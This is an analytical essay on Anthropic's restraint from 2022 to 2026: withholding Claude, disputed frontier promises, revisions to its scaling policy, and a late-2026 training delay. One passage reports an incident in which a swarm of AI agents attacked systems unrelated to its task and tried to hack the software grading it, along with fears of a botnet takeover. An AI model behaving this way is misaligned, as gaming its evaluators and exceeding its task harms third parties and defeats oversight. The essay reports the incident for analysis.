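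The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that the report was a pretext and that Altman wanted control of the board. The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman. Without Toner, they would have needed only Sutskever's vote to appoint new directors. This is a guess about Altman's motives, but it would explain why a passage in a think tank report led to an attempt to remove its author. Whether or not Gwern is right, the distrust existed before the praise for Anthropic set off the final quarrel.

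The crisis did not make OpenAI more cautious. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, testified in 2026 that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

It also produced an unusual sign of trust in Anthropic. While Altman was out, the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger, as Sutskever confirmed in court (97.9 WEVE). The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. The directors may have admired Anthropic's restraint, but they also needed a company that could take over frontier research at once, and Anthropic's leaders had worked at OpenAI.

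### Did safety researchers trust Anthropic more?

Perrigo reported in 2024 that many people in AI safety found Dario Amodei more credible than other executives who gave similar warnings. They saw the decision to withhold Claude as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money and acclaim. This is the most direct evidence that restraint earned trust, although Perrigo does not name any of these people or cite a survey.

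Much of that trust predated Claude. Seven more OpenAI employees had followed the founders to the company soon after it started. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who both had ties to effective altruism, a movement that took catastrophic risks from AI seriously early on. Anthropic also let a separate trust, whose members own no shares in the company, elect some of its directors. Withholding the chatbot gave people who already thought well of Anthropic another reason to do so. Some of them lost that trust later, when Anthropic's models reached the frontier.

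Toner also had links to this community. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. Her judgment may still be right, and she faced consequences for criticizing OpenAI. But her praise is weak evidence that Anthropic's restraint convinced anyone who was not already sympathetic.

Recruitment is harder to connect to the decision. The most prominent recruit, Jan Leike, had jointly led OpenAI's team for keeping very capable AI under human control. He joined Anthropic in May 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. Hetzner reports that he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI's management had not given his team the resources it had promised. Those complaints explain why he left OpenAI, and they concern events well after 2022. Anthropic's reputation probably made it an obvious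 place to go, but its research, its funding and his former colleagues there would have attracted him too.

### Governments and competitors

In July 2023 Amodei told American senators that AI systems able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025. He probably didn't owe the invitation to withholding Claude. Altman had testified two months earlier, so restraint was not a condition for being heard. Perrigo writes that ChatGPT "woke regulators up" to the risks Amodei had been worrying about for years. By then Anthropic was also one of the few companies building frontier models, which gave senators a reason to ask for its views.

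Anthropic's later access to officials can also be explained by its leaders' outreach. Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark spent much of 2023 and 2024 building relationships with lawmakers, the White House and national security officials, and argued that the United States should stay ahead of China. Amodei hoped to be able to warn the government of a "clear and present danger" if he found that AI was nearly impossible to make safe. He told Perrigo that such a warning would not yet be credible because he lacked strong enough evidence, which implies that even he did not expect a reputation for restraint to be enough.

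The government's goodwill toward Anthropic also had limits. By early March 2026, the Department of Defense had designated the company a "supply chain risk" and cut commercial ties with it, according to The Information's *AI Agenda*.

Anthropic's clearest influence on competitors came through its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Amodei had hoped for this, and called it a "race to the top". Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes such policies as "if-then commitments", which require a developer to have certain safeguards if its model gains a certain dangerous ability.

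Anthropic probably deserves some credit for the spread of public safety policies, since it published first. But governments were also interested in such commitments, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude explains little of this spread. In CSET's terms, a public safety policy ties a company's hands, while withholding Claude meant giving up revenue. Competitors copied the promise, which requires no sacrifice until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI think tank, warned that such voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive."

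Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion after the crisis, writing in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." Toner had helped argue that restraint shows a company's good intentions, but she did not think those intentions were enough to keep companies safe.

### Is a secret sacrifice a signal?

A skeptic can object that Anthropic revealed its sacrifice only afterwards, when doing so helped the company, and that Amodei emphasized the arms race even later.

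The objection is stronger against the motive than against the facts, since Anthropic had published a paper on a working chat assistant in April 2022. The Amodeis' March 2022 interview, which predates ChatGPT, also provides some support for the motive.

Secrecy makes the decision somewhat better evidence that the company was sincere, because a company that withholds a product without telling anyone gains almost no reputation from it at the time. In the formula above, *r* is then close to zero, so a company interested only in money would have waited only if waiting cost it nothing.

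But perhaps Anthropic expected to lose very little by waiting. In the summer of 2022 nobody there knew how popular chatbots would become, and the billions that Perrigo thinks the company lost became apparent only after ChatGPT's success. A signal shows how much a company cares only if the company expected to lose a lot, and Quek's experiments suggest that people give little credit for small installment costs.

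Because Anthropic kept its restraint secret, it also could not reassure competitors, who most needed to know about it. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage argues that competitors benefit from credible signals because they want to know they can avoid "cutting corners in order to keep up". OpenAI had no such assurance when it rushed to release ChatGPT.

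Anthropic could have told OpenAI privately that it did not plan to launch its chatbot. CSET cites a Cold War precedent, the hotline that let Washington send messages directly to Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But OpenAI would have had to trust a competitor's word, and Anthropic would have had to confirm that it had a chatbot good enough to compete.

### The influence OpenAI gained from ChatGPT

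OpenAI gained far more public and political attention by releasing ChatGPT than Anthropic did by withholding Claude. Karen Hao, interviewed in *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), said policymakers were "barely thinking about" OpenAI before ChatGPT. A year after its release, she thought they relied too heavily on AI companies, "OpenAI in particular", for advice on regulating the technology. She said officials always consulted the companies and then had to work out who else to ask.

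If Anthropic had launched first, officials might have turned to Amodei in the same way. Missing that chance was a real loss for a company that hoped to persuade governments to take AI risks seriously. But OpenAI, which did launch first, reduced the loss by using some of its influence to give similar warnings, which helped some of Anthropic's own worries reach government policy. Hao complained that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI contained "really intense existential risk driven concerns", which she took as evidence of how closely officials had listened to the companies.

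Anthropic also came to rely on commercial success for influence. Clark told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money." If that bet succeeds, competitors will have a selfish reason to copy Anthropic's safety work, but Anthropic has to sell its models to show this.

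## Did Anthropic keep avoiding the lead after 2022?

No. Starting with Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic released models that it presented as better than its rivals'. Several people say Dario Amodei had given them the impression that the company would not do this, but nobody has produced a written promise. Anthropic made a separate written promise in 2023 to stop developing models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a narrower one that depends on what its competitors are doing.

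### What Anthropic said publicly

Anthropic never published a promise to stay behind other companies. The closest statements are Amodei's March 2022 remarks against "racing ahead" and the sentence in *Core views* about the shrinking gap. Neither is a commitment, though a reader could take them as a policy.

Amodei came closer to describing a strategy in a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called Anthropic "relatively responsible" because it "didn't cause the big acceleration" that followed ChatGPT. After that, he said, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier." This remark is consistent with avoiding the lead, since a company can stay on the frontier without pushing it forward, but it is also consistent with ordinary competition.

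In a pitch to investors that leaked in 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

### What people say they heard privately

The most detailed private account comes from Gwern, who spoke with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. Gwern understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but "only release access to second-best models." It would wait for another company to release something better and then catch up, so that it could stay relevant without contributing to a race.

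Dustin Moskovitz, the early investor, had a similar impression from his own conversation with Amodei, believing Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." The date of that conversation is not public. A critic of Anthropic later reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same impression.

A reader who commented on *Core views* in March 2023 wrote that an employee had described the company in much the same way. That comment is valuable evidence because it was written a year before the dispute, while Gwern described the October conversation only after Claude 3 came out.

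Other employees remembered a looser strategy. One said that, before joining, he had understood it as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research, rather than never advancing the state of the art. Several others later told a forum member that the company had generally been trying to avoid the frontier but had never explicitly committed to doing so.

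These accounts make it likely that Anthropic's leaders intended in 2022 to avoid releasing the best model, and that they told people so. The evidence that they promised to keep doing this is much weaker, because it rests mainly on how a few listeners understood Amodei, and listeners can easily mistake a plan for a permanent commitment.

The investor pitch does not necessarily contradict the private assurances. Gwern pointed out that a company could train the best model and still sell only its second-best. A new competitor would then have to spend perhaps $10 billion to catch up, knowing that the leaders could cut prices or release what they had held back. Other forum members doubted that investors would put billions of dollars into a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main rival.

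### Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic launched the three Claude 3 models in March 2024. It said they set "new industry benchmarks" and that the largest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests of AI systems. It also said that it did not believe model intelligence was "anywhere near its limits" and that it planned frequent updates over the next few months.

People who had expected Anthropic to stay slightly behind were surprised. One argued that the announcement was misleading whether or not Opus beat its rivals, because Anthropic had either exaggerated the model's performance or released the kind of model it had led people to believe it would not.

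Opus's actual lead was small. A defender noted that it did much better than GPT-4 only on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and that it did worse overall than a November 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI had first released GPT-4 a year before Claude 3 and was obviously working on a successor. Opus therefore gave OpenAI little new evidence about what was possible, though Anthropic's claim to have the best model may have put some pressure on OpenAI to launch sooner.

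Anthropic did not use this defense. A forum member asked the company whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic reportedly answered that it had no such policy, and that it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. This answer establishes what the policy was in 2024, but not whether Anthropic had a different one in 2022.

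Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It again presented its new model as better than competing models, and charged a fifth of the price of Opus. Critics raised Moskovitz's account again and complained that the company still had not clarified its commitments after the confusion in March. From then on, Anthropic competed openly for the lead, and its new models regularly advanced the frontier.

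### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In the forum discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call*, one participant summarized the critics' case that Amodei had made a commitment to Moskovitz and that senior staff had privately given people in AI safety the impression that Anthropic would not go beyond the frontier, "although nobody has quotes." Critics thought this mattered even if Claude 3 did little harm, because a company that drops one assurance may drop others. They also thought the impression had helped Anthropic recruit engineers who would not have joined a company that was racing.

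Moskovitz and Gwern may have understood Amodei to be promising more than he meant to, or he may have expressed himself badly. Or he may have changed his mind after ChatGPT started the race. Some critics suspected that he had been vague on purpose, to reassure important people without committing to anything. One critic argued that even an honest misunderstanding would be serious, given how much money Anthropic was raising and how dangerous its technology might become.

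Defenders often agreed that the company had communicated poorly. One of them, in the same discussion, compared the affair to a "telephone game" in which people had lost track of important qualifiers, such as the word "meaningfully" in Moskovitz's version, as they passed the message on. Another participant wrote that most of them considered the release of Claude 3 reasonable, though at least one critic called it unreasonable given Anthropic's past commitments.

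Some defenders went further and argued that Anthropic should compete at the frontier, because it needs strong models for safety research and because money that goes to Anthropic might otherwise go to a less careful developer. A critic replied that Anthropic's fundraising had probably not made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. One defender conceded this but thought it was still useful if Google spent some of its money and computing power on Anthropic instead of on its own models.

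It seems most plausible that Anthropic changed its mind after ChatGPT came out. That fits the conversation in October 2022, the launch of Claude after others had moved first, and Amodei's later account of why Anthropic felt free to launch. But Anthropic never announced such a change, so people who had invested in the company or joined it because of the earlier strategy had to learn of the new one from a product launch.

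### From speeding up rivals to safe enough

By the time Claude 3 came out, Anthropic had a written policy, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, that was based on a model's risk of catastrophic harm rather than its effect on competition. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of such harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels."

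Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people with little training make biological weapons. Each level of ability required a set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, includes security measures that make the model harder to steal and filters that block dangerous answers. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

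This could lead to the opposite decision from the one implied by *Core views*, as two invented models show.

| Invented model | Is it far ahead of what the public can use? | Are its safeguards strong enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Much better than rivals at office work, with no dangerous abilities | Yes, so hold it back | Yes, so release it |
| Level with rivals, able to help make a biological weapon, with weak filters | No, so release it | No, so hold it back |

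Anthropic deliberately ignored competitors in the first version of the policy. It wrote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Anthropic wanted to avoid a race to the bottom in which each developer uses another's carelessness as an excuse. But the policy also gave it no reason to hold back a safe model that would make its rivals hurry.

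In 2024, an Anthropic employee acknowledged the shift, saying that the strategy was now to scale and deploy "only within the confines of the RSP." A critic replied that she had read the policy as a set of safety rules for a company that would stay at or behind the frontier anyway. Nothing in the policy contradicted her reading, and Anthropic had not told readers that the earlier idea of staying at or behind the frontier no longer applied.

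The policy did contain an exception for competition. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes how it expanded. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic also pressed the American government to act. Because this exception was in a footnote, many readers thought the promise to pause was unconditional.

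### The 2026 revision

Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and quoted an executive who had told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead."

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

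Anthropic therefore split its old promises into two groups. It still promises to do some things whatever its rivals do, including keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security that can resist most government attempts to steal a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

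An appendix about competitors still contains a promise to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which in February meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's obligations when it has such a model, or is about to, depend on which competitors are also close to having one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
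| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close and cannot make such an argument | No promise to delay |
| It cannot tell which of these applies | To use its best judgment |

The third situation is the most worrying, because a careless competitor is close behind, and it is where Anthropic has kept the most freedom. Uncertainty now also favors continuing. The old policy required adequate safeguards before Anthropic could go ahead, whereas the new one requires it to stop only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, who keep their best models and safety work partly secret.

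The new promise to wait, like the 2022 decision, applies only while Anthropic is ahead, but its purpose is different. According to Amodei, Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 to avoid starting a race. Under the new policy, it would use a lead it already had to make its own model safer. A company that sold only second-best models could still have such a lead in private, but one that stayed behind in research would never have to wait.

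Anthropic later softened the revision slightly. In April 2026, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover. These additions make Anthropic's intentions clearer but do not oblige it to do anything.

### Why Anthropic's policy team wanted the change

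Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and started pushing for the change the next month. He thought the policy had worked well when it set hard but achievable goals. For instance, it got many teams to cooperate on making Claude harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which he doubted would have happened otherwise.

Meeting the goals for more advanced models, however, would have required protecting Claude against theft by the most capable governments, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do that without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect was similar. He thought a pause would be a mistake because some companies not far behind would use it to try to overtake Anthropic.

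He also argued that the old promise made Anthropic's risk assessments less trustworthy. If the company announced that a model had crossed a high danger threshold, it would have to pause, so its staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model had not. He did not think their judgments had been unreasonable. But such pressure is a serious flaw in any policy that lets a company decide for itself when its most burdensome obligations begin.

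Karnofsky also doubted that pausing would serve as a useful warning. He expected a long period in which developers could neither show that their models were safe nor convince others that the models were dangerous. A company that paused then might only look alarmist. He added that the leader in a race is better placed to propose that everyone slow down, since nobody can accuse it of asking for a truce because it is losing.

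That last argument reverses the reported strategy of 2022, because it treats leading the race as a way to end it. It depends on the leader making the offer and on rivals trusting the leader to honor it. One critic pointed out that Karnofsky also had a personal stake in Anthropic's success through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, though this does not make his arguments wrong.

### What critics made of it

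The harshest critics again complained about broken trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often in response to his complaints about the earlier assurances on the frontier. They contrasted those vague assurances with the policy, which they called a real commitment that he should hold them to. If his account is right, Anthropic's staff responded to complaints about the loss of one promise by pointing to another, which the company then weakened as well.

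Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for leading people to think it had made a binding promise. He said he would have designed a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known people would treat it as one. In his view, the policies were meant to push companies to improve their safeguards and prepare the way for regulation. He had never expected them to produce a long voluntary pause.

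In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments." But he appreciated the honesty and thought breaking the commitments officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later.

Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first but came to support it on balance. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they thought openly admitting this was better than making a promise the company would break under pressure. They also welcomed the new requirement that Anthropic publish a report every three to six months assessing the overall risk from its models and explaining why it is going ahead.

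Williams and Freund still thought something valuable had been lost, because a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious and might have prompted governments to act. They thought a report that admits high risk and then justifies a release would not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by then, and Williams and Freund worried that some would weaken their promises as Anthropic had, without copying its new reports. They added that if Anthropic believes no company can solve this problem alone, it should campaign harder for regulation.

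### The first test of the new promise

The revision soon had a practical effect. On November 10, 2026, the same month as its six-week training delay, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on any existing model.

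That threshold is close to the one at which, by Karnofsky's account, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unless the safeguards were ready. Under the new policy, reaching it mainly commits Anthropic to a program of work. The company must pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all important development work and have AI search them for threats, and test its models systematically for dangerous goals. It must also publish its findings and submit them to outside review.

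Under the appendix, Anthropic also has to delay if a two-part condition is met. By July, the company had tied the definition of a "highly capable" model to this same threshold, so expecting to build one soon could be enough to meet the first part. The second part requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which would be hard for Anthropic to establish with OpenAI and Google working on the same problem. The filing states only that the company was "evaluating the implications."

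Anthropic had meanwhile returned to the pace of AI development, which its safety policy had left out. In a roadmap published on October 19, it wrote that rules against deploying dangerous models might need an additional element to address that pace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It planned to publish a framework that would treat the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards on any one model.

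## What is Anthropic holding back in late 2026, and have rivals followed?

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models and kept secret most of the best evidence on how much AI is speeding up its research. As of early December, no rival seems to have announced a matching delay. OpenAI proposed shared limits on the day Anthropic revealed its delay, but competitors that agree to withhold products risk breaking antitrust law.

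### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Dario Amodei used to think that slowing AI down would achieve little. When people called for a pause in 2023, he saw no good use for the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He thought that using them to study the dangers of AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

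In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software grading them. The damage was small, and Amodei acknowledged that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic. But he feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

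Amodei believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to work on alignment. He proposed three steps: AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step by itself, but the other two required the cooperation of other companies and governments.

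Some employees of Anthropic's competitors already agreed with the general idea. In July, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, both signed. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Anthropic's endorsement.

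### What Anthropic delayed

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moves from proposals to describing what Anthropic had done. Amodei published it on November 30, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic had recently postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January because it decided they needed better alignment and security than it could provide at the time.

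The delay is at least six weeks, counting from November 20 to January 1. If Anthropic had planned to start at the beginning of November, it is closer to two months. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic wants to use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

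Some news reports described this as a delayed release. Nolan (2026) correctly reported that Anthropic had pushed back training, but the headline was *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A model that starts pretraining in January would be released later, since it will need further training and testing before anyone outside the company can use it.

The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic had also paused some releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei mentioning these pauses separately. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model.

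| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and the security of the weights |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |
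| Use of new models to improve later ones | 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier | To limit how fast AI can speed up its own development |

None of these reasons is about competitors, but the delays may still slow the race a little because rivals cannot copy or react to a model that Anthropic has not trained. Amodei acknowledged Anthropic's effect on the speed of the race, writing that a leading company has more power to improve the industry's safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

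Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the training delay changed. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and might have spent the next few weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose Anthropic if it was using the announcement as cover.

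Johnson reports that Anthropic has given the evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access. They may be able to check whether the company really had a training run planned for November.

Anthropic has also moved staff, which may slow it for longer than six weeks. In recent months it transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models. Nolan reports that they moved indefinitely. Anthropic is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Some of the reassigned employees' work may still make models more capable, as Anthropic's research on human feedback did in 2022.

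### How much does a 14-day wait slow AI down?

Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei considers this a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

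AI companies have used models in their research for years, mostly for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without any human understanding how, and that successor could do the same. Amodei thinks no company should allow this, but it is hard to say exactly where ordinary assistance ends. He wants a waiting period, which avoids part of that problem because it applies to every kind of capabilities research. He called it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop," comparing it to the rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

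Amodei recommended that a future law set a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shorter figure. The Reuters report *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) describes the difference as a sign of investors' pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen it.

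*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of these measures using a forecasting model developed by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

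| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The delay can be longer than a single wait because the developer has to wait again after each new model. Suppose a company trains six models on the way to superintelligence. If all research stopped during each wait, the total delay would be:

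*6 × 14 days = 84 days*

The researchers would keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock point out that it is only slightly behind the new one, so the company loses much less time.

The six-week training delay has even less effect by this measure. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though the true figure is probably slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments during the delay, so the model they start training in January may benefit from methods they would not have had in November.

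These estimates are very uncertain. They all come from versions of one forecasting model, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm them. The waiting-period estimates also assume that developers keep waiting throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. But even the 60-day wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said would make a large difference.

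Six weeks could be enough for Anthropic to fix a serious security weakness, even if the delay barely changes when powerful AI arrives. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Earlier in November, Anthropic had withheld information explicitly to avoid helping rivals. It had let METR study its internal data and interview its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast (with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help probably accounted for most of the increase (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in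 2027*).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

That is a clearer statement about acceleration than anything Amodei wrote about the training delay. It is also plausible, since a competitor could copy any details in the evidence about which research tasks AI now does well and how Anthropic organizes the work. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position, as it does with the research details missing from the Mythos Preview system card.

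The redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's conclusion. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Another expert with access to the same data might have read it differently.

An earlier Anthropic report shows how much a public version can leave out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

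The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but "not yet by a factor of 2" could also describe a speed-up of 1.3. A lawmaker reading the public report could have concluded that Anthropic was comfortably below 2, when the company was not sure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

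METR reduced the loss by disclosing the redactions and listing important evidence that it could not discuss. Its public conclusions help people who have to decide whether to limit the speed of AI development. The redactions may have made Anthropic's methods harder to copy, but competitors could still learn from the conclusions that using AI for AI research can work. This probably mattered less to them than it would have a year or two earlier, because other leading companies were already automating their research.

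### What has changed since 2022

In 2022, Anthropic withheld Claude without announcing it, and a rumor led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT. This time competitors know that Anthropic will not start pretraining its next model before January, so they have less reason to fear a sudden release. They also know they have at least six weeks to gain ground, which could tempt them to hurry.

Delaying training also restrains Anthropic's own researchers, whereas they could use the first Claude while the company withheld it. They can still use Anthropic's other unreleased models, within limits the company has set.

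In 2022 Anthropic was a small company with no product to protect. It is now one of the leading developers and has public shareholders. A leader that slows down can slow the frontier itself, at least until someone passes it, but it also puts its lead at risk. By Amodei's account, only a few months usually separate the American frontier companies, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to twelve months. If Anthropic's lead over its closest rival is three months, or 13 weeks, a six-week delay could use up almost half of it:

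*6 ÷ 13 ≈ 46%*

That is the most Anthropic could lose from the delay if the rival kept moving at full speed and Anthropic gained nothing from the extra weeks. Lifland estimates that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, which would make the loss far smaller. Both calculations may be right, because a late start can push back the next product by weeks while barely slowing research.

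Amodei's explanation for the 2026 delay is close to one he gave for delaying the first Claude. In his Council on Foreign Relations interview, he said Anthropic had delayed that model because the technology was so new that the company was unsure of its safety properties. In his February 2026 account of the first Claude, he emphasized the fear of starting a chatbot race. That reason no longer applies, because the race has been going on for four years.

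The most important difference from 2022 is that Amodei now asks others to slow down too. Anthropic made no such request then, and could hardly have done so without revealing what it had built. In the second essay, he said that Anthropic's actions were first steps toward following the law he wants Congress to pass. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He wants Anthropic to show "that responsible practices are possible" and to spread them by competing for staff and customers.

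Amodei says, for example, that he asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This seems more likely to work for a safety team or a published policy than for a delay, which a competitor can match only by giving up time.

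### The share price and the critics

After Anthropic announced the delay, its shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The rise may have had little to do with the delay. Nolan reports that rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumors and some experts doubted them, but they could have affected the price. Investors may also have thought that six weeks made no difference to the company's profits, or that better security would prevent an expensive disaster.

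A delay that raised Anthropic's share price would be weaker evidence of its sincerity than one that cost the company money. But Anthropic could not have known beforehand how investors would react.

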